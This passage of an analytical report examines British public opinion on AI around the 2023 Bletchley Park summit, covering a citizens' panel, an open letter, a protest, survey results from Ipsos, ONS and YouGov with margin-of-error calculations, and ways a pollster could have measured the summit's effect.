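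3. Efforts to raise awareness of AI in schools, homes and workplaces, covering risks such as social media addiction as well as opportunities.
4. Training to help people work alongside AI, perhaps from a fund that employers would pay into.
5. A continuing national conversation about AI, with the panel kept in being.
6. Collaboration on a vision of life in which AI serves human needs.
7. Transparency from everyone involved. One example was a "black box flight recorder" for AI models, which would protect companies' secrets but let others see what had happened when something went wrong.

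Some of these are as hard to disagree with as the statements in the polls. The employer-funded training and the flight recorder are more specific, and a company could reasonably object to either. Members also raised difficulties that the polls had left out. One who wanted better teaching about AI asked "where is this money going to come from?", according to *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, the event's own report.

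In the same report, members asked why Britain was not planning binding law like the European Union's. "How are you going to regulate if you don't have repercussions?" one said. This put them at odds with the summit, where companies and governments agreed on voluntary testing. Members also set limits on the use of AI. For example, they did not want it to replace judges or jurors (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6*).

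None of the seven recommendations mentions the AI Safety Institute or testing models before release. Three weeks earlier, most of Deltapoll's UK respondents had supported a safety institute and independent testing. The panel's members may well have agreed, but neither idea was among their priorities when they wrote their own list.

### What members thought of the summit

Members reviewed the summit and the Fringe together, so it is hard to tell which event some of their comments were about. They were glad that the Bletchley Declaration acknowledged the importance of AI safety, and that speakers had compared AI with nuclear power and airlines, where safety systems already exist. They also welcomed the emphasis on regulation and the attention to jobs, education, elections and the creative industries.

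Panel members wanted to hear more about climate change, the power of technologists, the involvement of citizens and the harm that AI was already doing, particularly through social media. They also wanted to hear more about how catastrophic risks would be prevented, including "practical safety systems" to deal with AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction.

During a Fringe session on 1 November, members asked whether the discussion should start from what is good for society instead of from the technology. This was a fair challenge to an agenda that the organisers had built around a type of AI model, although ministers could have answered that some dangers need attention whatever kind of society people want.

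### How their views changed

On the first call, Connected by Data asked members for one word to describe how they felt about AI. The answers included "frightened", "nervous" and "trepidation", but also "curious", "intrigued" and "potential". Tennison and Davies later wrote in *Let's give people power over AI* that fear had been the predominant emotion at the start, but the ten words in the first bulletin suggest a more mixed group.

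Members became more hopeful as they learned what AI could not do. In one session, ChatGPT named Boris Johnson as prime minister, more than a year after he had left office, because its training data stopped in January 2022. Scientists also explained that medical AI depends on the data available to it. "Understanding the limits seems to help us be more hopeful," a facilitator said in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3* (Davies, 2023).

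This kind of reassurance dates quickly. Companies have since connected their chatbots to live web searches, and the summit's organisers were mainly worried about models more capable than the ones members tried. Someone who felt calmer about AI in everyday life after learning that ChatGPT's information was out of date could still have good reason to worry about later models.

Not all members reached the same view. One was "still on the fence" but with different hopes and concerns. Another had stopped hoping that AI would go away and decided to learn about it. Members also developed new worries, including AI's effect on education and the climate, and the possibility that a use that was good in the public sector might be dangerous in a private company.

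A facilitator quoted in the AI Fringe report said that by the end "a number of participants" had fewer fears and a more positive attitude. This is weaker evidence than a count. Asking each member to rate their concern from 0 to 10 on the first call and again on the last day would have shown how many changed their minds, and by how much.

### How far the panel speaks for the public

The panel's eleven members were far too few to represent the public. Even a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. The members were also volunteers from a list of volunteers, and they had to be free to spend four days in London. The published selection criteria cover familiarity with AI but not opinions about it, so the panel could have been more hopeful or more fearful about AI than the country as a whole.

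The organiser's views are a bigger problem. On 30 October, the day before members arrived in London, Connected by Data helped to publish an open letter attacking the summit. Mozilla, which funded the panel, also signed the letter, and one of its advisers, Abeba Birhane, supported the members' first discussion. Tennison and Davies explain that the organisers asked members to imagine how people might be involved in future decisions about AI. It is therefore unsurprising that three of the seven recommendations call for citizens to have a role in governing AI or for the panel to continue. Members who enjoyed taking part may also have been more likely than other people to favour citizens' panels.

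The programme probably influenced members too. The Fringe's organisers wanted to broaden the discussion beyond frontier AI, so members probably heard more about work, elections and social media than about biological weapons or loss of control. They might have produced a different list after a week with the summit's own delegates.

However, members did not simply adopt the organiser's position. The open letter dismissed existential risk as remote speculation, but the panel wanted more practical work on AI as a weapon of mass destruction. Members had heard from Meta and a government official as well as campaigners.

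The recommendations least influenced by the organiser's campaign are therefore the most informative. After a week on the subject, members still wanted global governance, help for workers and openness about failures. This is consistent with the polls, in which large majorities wanted a global watchdog and worried about jobs. The panel's results suggest that people can still hold such views after several days of learning and argument, which a poll of people hearing about the summit for the first time could not have shown.

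### Whether the panel influenced policy

There is little sign that the panel changed government policy. Davies expected the independent evaluation to be finished about three weeks after the presentation, which was enough time to assess how well the process had worked but not to detect an effect on policy. In a March 2024 article, Connected by Data said the panel was having a "ripple effect" on discussions about policymaking, but listed getting policymakers to take the recommendations seriously as a remaining challenge.

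Members did reach some influential audiences. Two of them, Janet and Sharif, helped open a digital ethics conference held by the trade body techUK in December 2023. Three members, possibly including Janet or Sharif, later spoke to more than 40 people from 11 businesses, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI*.

The government responded to the consultation on its AI white paper in early 2024. The AI Fringe's organisers were encouraged that the response covered issues raised at the Fringe, such as bias, privacy and skills. Many other groups had also raised these issues, so the response is not good evidence of the panel's influence.

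The most specific effect credited to the panel by anyone outside Connected by Data is on research. The University of Sheffield's *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people's experiences and opinions* thanks members for advice that led researchers to publish the findings of their review of public attitudes to AI as an online comic. The government does not seem to have given citizens the permanent role that the panel wanted. In June 2026, researchers were still urging it to set up a standing citizens' assembly on AI, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

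### The open letter and the complaint of exclusion

More than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners signed the letter to Sunak, which Connected by Data coordinated with the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group. They argued that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI" while large technology companies helped to shape the rules. They wanted Sunak to address harms that were already happening, such as people being fired by algorithm or judged by their postcode when they applied for a loan. They also asked for affected communities to have an "equal seat at the table", at the summit and in the work that followed.

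Sunak responded to the complaint about the agenda by saying that existential risk was nothing to lose sleep over yet but that the consequences would be "incredibly serious", Computer Weekly reported. Matt Clifford explained the limited guest list by saying that the venue had room for only 100 people, according to Verdict.

The summit's small venue did not limit how many members of the public officials could speak to beforehand. But in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2* (2023), Davies complained that the government's consultations before the summit had included few, if any, direct discussions with the public. Officials had nevertheless concluded that "public scepticism and fears" were holding back the use of AI, and seemed to favour a communications campaign about its benefits. The panel's experience suggests that such a campaign might not have worked well, since members became more hopeful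 partly by learning about AI's faults.

Marietje Schaake of Stanford University told delegates at Bletchley about calls to include randomly selected citizens in bodies that advise on AI.

The letter shows what many organised groups thought, but not how many people agreed with them. The TUC's member unions had 5.5 million members, and other signatories included Amnesty International and the American union federation AFL-CIO. The leaders of these groups could sign without balloting their members, some of whom live outside Britain. Some members may never have heard of the letter, or may have disagreed with it.

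Some of the public probably shared the general complaint. A 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute survey, which the University of Edinburgh cites, found that 60% of UK adults did not feel they had meaningful input into government decisions about AI. However, the survey came two years after the summit and measured a broader grievance than the guest list.

### The protest at Bletchley Park

The campaign group PauseAI protested outside Bletchley Park on 1 November. Its members wanted an immediate and indefinite pause on the research and development of frontier AI. On its page about the protest, PauseAI (2023) praised the government for holding the summit and funding safety research but objected to Clifford calling a pause "premature".

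PauseAI wanted governments to regulate models and restrict computer hardware before training began, because a dangerous capability would be hard to contain once it existed. It also asked companies to say publicly that they would support a pause in principle, and asked summit guests to put safety ahead of economic growth. It thought ministers were too relaxed about timing because they relied on forecasts made before ChatGPT's release.

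Izzy Rowley went to Bletchley for the Islington Tribune and found rain, high metal fences and police on foot, bicycles and horses. Rowley's article *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…* (2023) quotes a protester, Kabir Kumar, who feared that his eight-year-old sister would not live to adulthood. John Angus, a local passer-by, complained to Rowley that the town had no work beyond "nail bars and takeaways", and expected AI to take over, as in *The Terminator*.

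Neither PauseAI nor Rowley says how many people protested, but an exact count would not measure public opinion anyway. Only people with very strong views were likely to protest in the rain outside a fenced-off conference on a Wednesday. People who stayed away may have agreed with the protesters but had to work or not known about the protest. PauseAI itself relied on opinion polls to argue that most people wanted governments to stop companies building superintelligent AI.

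The PauseAI protesters thought delegates were doing too little about extinction, while the letter's signatories thought they were talking about it too much. By early 2026, campaigners with both kinds of concern were marching together in London. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* quotes PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, telling a crowd outside Google DeepMind that they had come for reasons ranging from safety to labour and art, but all wanted AI companies to slow down.

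## Before and after: did concern about advanced AI rise?

The summit does not seem to have made people in Britain noticeably more worried about AI. Ipsos asked the public the same questions about six weeks before it and nearly five months after it, and the answers barely differed. Worry had already grown by June 2023, and it grew again after August 2024, but the timing does not suggest that the summit caused either rise.

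### The two Ipsos surveys

Ipsos drew both samples from its random probability panel, KnowledgePanel UK, which has more than 25,000 members. Ipsos gives offline households tablets and internet access, so both surveys could include people an ordinary online poll would miss.

| Answer | September 2023 (5,098 people) | March 2024 (5,150 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Know at least a fair amount about AI | 25% | 26% |
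| AI is more of a risk than an opportunity for UK society | 39% | 39% |
| More of a risk for the UK's national security | 52% | 53% |
| More of a risk for the UK economy | 32% | 33% |
| More of a risk for them personally | 29% | 29% |
| Use generative AI very or fairly often in their personal life | 11% | 11% |

None of these figures moved by more than a point. The margin of error on a change has to allow for chance in both surveys:

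margin of error = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂ )

For knowledge of AI, the first term is 0.25 × 0.75 / 5,098, or 0.0000368, and the second is 0.26 × 0.74 / 5,150, or 0.0000374. Their sum is 0.0000742, and its square root is 0.0086. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points, so chance could easily produce a one-point rise.

The margin for the question about society is 1.9 points, so the share of people who saw AI as more of a risk could have risen by nearly two points without Ipsos detecting it. If a fifth of the public had followed the summit, the share among them could have risen by about nine points undetected. Ipsos' results are good evidence against a large change in national opinion, but they do not rule out a moderate change among a small audience.

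One answer did move by more than its margin of 1.3 points. The share who saw AI as more of an opportunity for national security fell from 13% to 11%. This could be a real loss of optimism on the subject closest to the summit's agenda. But Ipsos asked about four subjects in both surveys, with three main answers to each, and it would not be surprising if chance alone pushed one of those 12 comparisons past its margin. Rounding could also have exaggerated the fall. Ipsos reported no significant shifts.

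Ipsos labelled its later chart of risks and opportunities with September's sample size. The label is almost certainly a mistake, because six of the chart's 12 figures differ from those Ipsos published for September.

The totals could also hide changes in opposite directions. Sunak warned of serious dangers and offered peace of mind in the same speech, so he may have alarmed some listeners and reassured others. If he had divided the public, fewer people would probably have called AI as much an opportunity as a risk. But the share who saw it that way for society rose slightly, from 35% to 37%. A better check would be to compare the answers of people who took both surveys, which would show whether many had changed their minds. If Ipsos drew the two samples independently, about 1,000 panel members would have answered both times.

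### Questions that Ipsos did not repeat

The Ipsos question most relevant to the summit was about extinction. In September, 19% thought it likely and 54% thought it unlikely. Ipsos's later publication gives no March figure, so it doesn't show whether the summit made extinction seem more likely.

The direction of any change would have been hard to predict. Ipsos found in September that people who knew at least a fair amount about AI were more likely to have an opinion either way on extinction. A summit that taught people about AI might therefore have increased both the 19% and the 54%.

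In its 2024 publication, Ipsos reprinted its September 2023 findings that 60% thought the UK government was doing too little to regulate AI and 59% thought regulation was developing more slowly than the technology. The matching figures are therefore not evidence that opinion stayed the same. Ipsos finished these interviews five weeks before Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute, so they can't show how people reacted to it either.

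It is less clear when Ipsos found that seven in ten people wanted Britain to take a leading role on AI safety. The result appears only in the 2024 publication, next to a chart that gives September's sample size, which suggests a September date. But Ipsos left the result out of its 2023 publication, and it had mislabelled another chart. The date is also uncertain for the 58% who doubted that countries could work together effectively on AI safety. If they said so in March, most people were still sceptical after 28 countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration. There is only one figure for each question, so neither result can show a change.

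Ipsos also asked how comfortable people were with 28 uses of AI, from managing traffic to marking exams, but it asked only one of the two samples about each use. In March, only about three in ten people trusted the UK government to use AI safely or responsibly, but there is no September figure for comparison.

### The days around the summit

Ipsos would have missed a rise in concern that began in November and faded by March. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) is more useful here because one of its surveys about AI happened to start on the day the summit opened. ONS (2023) collected answers from 2,370 adults in Great Britain between 1 and 12 November. The ONS had asked the same questions that summer and has repeated them since.

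| Fieldwork | Sample | More risks than benefits | Don't know | Agree that AI will benefit them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 July–1 October 2023 | 12,511 | 28% | 16% | 32% |
| 1–12 November 2023 | 2,370 | 26% | 12% | 38% |
| 10 April–30 June 2024 | 11,755 | 27% | 12% | 37% |
| 7 August–1 September 2024 | 2,254 | 25% | 10% | Not given |
| 3–28 June 2026 | 3,510 | 38% | 5% | 36% |

People appeared to become more positive about AI around the time of the summit. The share who expected to benefit from AI rose by six percentage points, nearly three times the margin of error.

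A change in the questionnaire may explain much of this. The ONS showed respondents a definition of AI with examples, which, according to the ONS, included self-driving vehicles and facial recognition that summer. On 1 November, it introduced a new version that dropped the vehicles, added Alexa, Siri and recommendations for music and television, and described facial recognition as a way to unlock a phone. People probably see the benefit of music recommendations more easily than that of self-driving vehicles.

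The change makes it risky to compare November with the summer, since the friendlier examples could have hidden a rise in concern. But the ONS kept almost the same definition until the following autumn, so November can be compared with the months after it. The share who saw more risks than benefits was 26% in November and 27% in spring 2024 (ONS, 2024), whereas a brief scare would have made the November figure higher than the later ones. The share who expected to benefit was also steady, at 38% in November and 39% in early January (ONS, 2024).

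The margin of error on the change between November and spring is about 1.9 points, so a temporary rise of more than two or three points is unlikely. A lasting rise of that size would probably have shown up in the Ipsos surveys. Together, the Ipsos and ONS results rule out most ways the summit could have made the public much more worried about AI in general.

The ONS and Ipsos results provide less evidence about attitudes to advanced AI in particular. A viewer who had just learned that AI might help someone design a virus could still tell the ONS that the benefits and risks were equal, especially after reading a definition full of household gadgets. Ipsos' question on extinction was the only one either organisation asked about catastrophe.

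### AI's place among other issues

People can become more worried about something without making it a higher priority. Before the summit, 4% of Public First's respondents made regulating new technologies a priority, compared with 44% for energy bills and 28% for the level of immigration.

Dupont argued that this was too demanding a test, since other abstract issues, such as speeding up scientific progress and tackling racism, scored similarly low. When Public First asked about AI by itself, 53% supported strict regulation even if it slowed the technology's benefits, and only 3% wanted no new regulation. In another Public First poll, 70% thought AI at least as intelligent as a human would be dangerous. Most people therefore saw a danger, but very few ranked it among the government's top priorities.

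Each month, Ipsos telephones about 1,000 British adults and asks them to name the most important issue facing the country, and then any others. It does not read out a list, so its question measures salience more directly than Public First's. Neither Ipsos' *Issues Index October 2023* (2023) nor Ipsos' *Issues Index December 2023* (2023) has a category for AI or technology.

Anyone who named AI was presumably counted under "other", which accounted for 11% of people in October and 9% in December. The share who named AI was probably far below these upper limits, because "other" covered every subject without its own category. Ipsos' *Issues Index November 2023* (2023) has results from 8 to 14 November, the week after the summit. Only 3% gave an "other" answer when asked for the single most important issue, the same as in October and December. Even if all of them had said AI, it would have come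 well behind immigration, on 9%.

Other issues did get more mentions that autumn. The share of people who named immigration rose from 22% in October to 29% in December, well beyond the margin of error. Ipsos' *The economy remains the most mentioned important issue facing Britain* (2023) also records more mentions of defence and foreign affairs in November, although the top five issues did not change. People clearly could change their answers within weeks, but there is no sign that the summit led many of them to name AI.

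The ONS, which lets people choose as many issues as they like, also found little change in the top issues. The share choosing the cost of living was 89% in both the second half of October (ONS, 2023) and the second half of November (ONS, 2023), while the share choosing the NHS went from 84% to 87%.

Ipsos has since added a category for AI to its survey, but AI does not rank high. In Ipsos' *Issues Index January 2026* (2026), 2% mentioned AI or technology, and fewer than one person in 200 called it the most important issue. AI was not among the 11 most common answers in Ipsos' *Issues Index July 2026* (2026), the lowest of which scored 11%.

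In January 2026, YouGov (2026) surveyed 2,121 adults for iNHouse, and only 5% put "technology and AI" among the three most important issues facing the country, even when choosing from a list. Public First found a similar share, 4%, before the summit. The questions differed, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that AI became a higher priority for the public in the more than two years between the polls.

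Issue polls may understate worry about AI because people can describe it as worry about something else. A call-centre worker who expects a chatbot to replace her might tell Ipsos that her main concern is unemployment, and Ipsos would then count her under unemployment rather than AI.

### Concern rose before the summit and again much later

Since 2016, YouGov has asked people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. The share choosing robots or AI was 5% in 2016 and 7% in February 2022, then rose to 17%, as YouGov reported in *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023). Support for government contingency plans against threats from robots and AI also rose by 20 points in a year, to 64%.

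YouGov published these results in June 2023, shortly after the experts' warning about extinction and about five months before the summit. ChatGPT had also come out since the previous survey. Anyone who compared 2022 with 2024 could easily credit the summit with a rise that had happened before it.

People had become more likely to name AI as a possible cause of extinction, but the share who expected an extinction event in their lifetime, between 9% and 11%, was no higher than the year before. Far more people, 55%, still named nuclear war as a possible cause.

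Opinion then seems to have settled. YouGov found almost no change in answers to its other questions about AI between May and October 2023. The share of Public First's respondents who expected human-level AI by the end of the 2030s also barely changed, from 49% to 47% a year later (Center for Data Innovation, 2024).

The clearest later rise is in the ONS survey, where 38% of adults thought AI had more risks than benefits in June 2026, up from 25% in August 2024 (ONS, 2026). Chance cannot plausibly explain a 13-point rise. Wording may explain a little of it, because the ONS had changed its definition of AI again and had put self-driving vehicles back among the examples. The share answering "don't know" also fell from 10% to 5%, but even if all of those people had moved to "more risks", eight points of the rise would remain unexplained.

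The share who disagreed that AI would benefit them rose from 14% in November 2023 to 17% in spring 2024, 20% in August 2025 and 27% in June 2026. It rose more in the last ten months than in the previous 21. An effect of the summit would more likely have been strongest in November 2023 and weakened as people forgot about it.

### High figures that do not show a rise

Several polls since the summit have found a lot of worry, but most cannot be compared with anything from 2023:

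- In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of people were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity. This is a much looser idea than extinction, and "could" makes it easy to agree.
- In April 2026, 41% of people surveyed for King's College London's *AI and the future of work* were afraid of AI and 48% would rather avoid it. Only 24% thought it was positive for humanity.
- The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology concluded from its 2024 tracker survey that concerns dominated people's perceptions of AI, but this describes opinion that year and not how it had changed.

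*The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025) presented ControlAI's January 2025 poll as a sign that the public and ministers disagreed. The poll did not show growing alarm, because support for a ban on smarter-than-human AI had stayed at 60%.

The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* offers weak evidence that concern had risen by 2025. In the institute's poll with Ipsos, 39% saw AI as a risk for the economy and 20% as an opportunity. In Ipsos' March 2024 survey, the figures were 33% and 23%. The difference could reflect a real change in opinion, or a change in the wording, the available answers or the way Ipsos found its respondents.

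### What else could explain the later rise

By June 2026, people had far more experience of AI than at the time of the summit. The ONS found that 41% had knowingly used it for work or education in the past year, up from 25% in spring 2024. The technology had also become much more capable. Dupont predicted before the summit that alarm could rise very quickly once AI's abilities and dangers became more concrete. The later rise in concern fits that prediction better than the idea of a delayed reaction to the summit.

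The kinds of worry that grew also suggest that the summit did not cause the rise, since they concern everyday harms that its organisers had mostly left to others. In the summer before the summit, 68% thought AI could make it hard for them to tell whether news or information was fake. By June 2026, 81% did. The share worried about their personal data rose from 72% to 77%, while the share who thought AI could improve their access to healthcare fell from 31% to 20%.

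Worry about jobs is another likely cause. In June 2026, almost half of adults under 50 thought AI could put their job at risk. The share of all adults who called employment an important issue rose from 31% in June 2024 to 54% two years later. The ONS did not ask how much of that rise was due to AI, and an ordinary shortage of work would have raised the figure too.

Greater use of AI does not necessarily make people more worried. About six in ten adults under 50 had used AI for work or education, compared with 3% of those aged 70 and over, yet the ONS found no difference between age groups in the share who saw more risks than benefits. Ipsos found in 2024 that people who knew more about AI tended to trust it more. Wider use could have reassured some people while news about fake videos or redundancies worried others, and the ONS figures show only the combined result.

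The summit may have raised concern indirectly. The AI Safety Institute was launched there, and people who had never heard of Bletchley could have been worried by news of dangers its researchers later found. But the government might have set up the institute without a summit, and the same news could have come from companies or universities. A survey taken two and a half years later cannot separate these possibilities.

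### How a pollster could have measured the summit's effect

Ipsos could have interviewed the same 5,000 people in the last week of October and again a week after the summit. Re-interviewing people measures change more precisely than surveying two separate samples, because lasting differences in temperament and politics between people cancel out. If the correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.6, the margin of error on a change would fall from about 1.9 points to 1.2.

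A shorter gap would reduce the influence of other events but not eliminate it. To deal with the rest, Ipsos would have needed to ask in the second interview whether people had heard of the summit, and then compare the two groups:

estimated effect = change among those who had heard of it − change among those who had not

Suppose concern rose from 40% to 46% among people who had heard of the summit, and from 38% to 40% among everyone else. The two-point rise in the second group would be treated as the effect of everything else that happened that fortnight. Subtracting it from the six-point rise in the first group would give an estimated effect of four points.

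This calculation assumes that both groups' opinions would have changed by the same amount without the summit. People who follow the news closely would also have seen other stories about AI, so the four points could include the effect of those stories. Interviewing people several times before the summit would show whether the groups' opinions had already been moving apart.

An experiment would avoid this problem. In December, a pollster could have shown a random half of a sample a real television report about the summit and the other half a report about something unrelated. The pollster could then have asked everyone how worried they were about AI helping to make weapons or escaping human control. Any difference between the halves larger than chance would be due to the report.

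The pollster would need to ask again a month later to find out whether the effect had lasted. It could also ask people to name the most likely causes of human extinction in their own words, as in an earlier survey of American and Dutch respondents that Rethink Priorities (2024) describes. This would test whether the report had made AI come to mind more readily.

The experiment would measure how watching a report affects people, including those who would not normally watch one. To estimate the effect on the whole country, the pollster would also need to know how many people had seen such a report.
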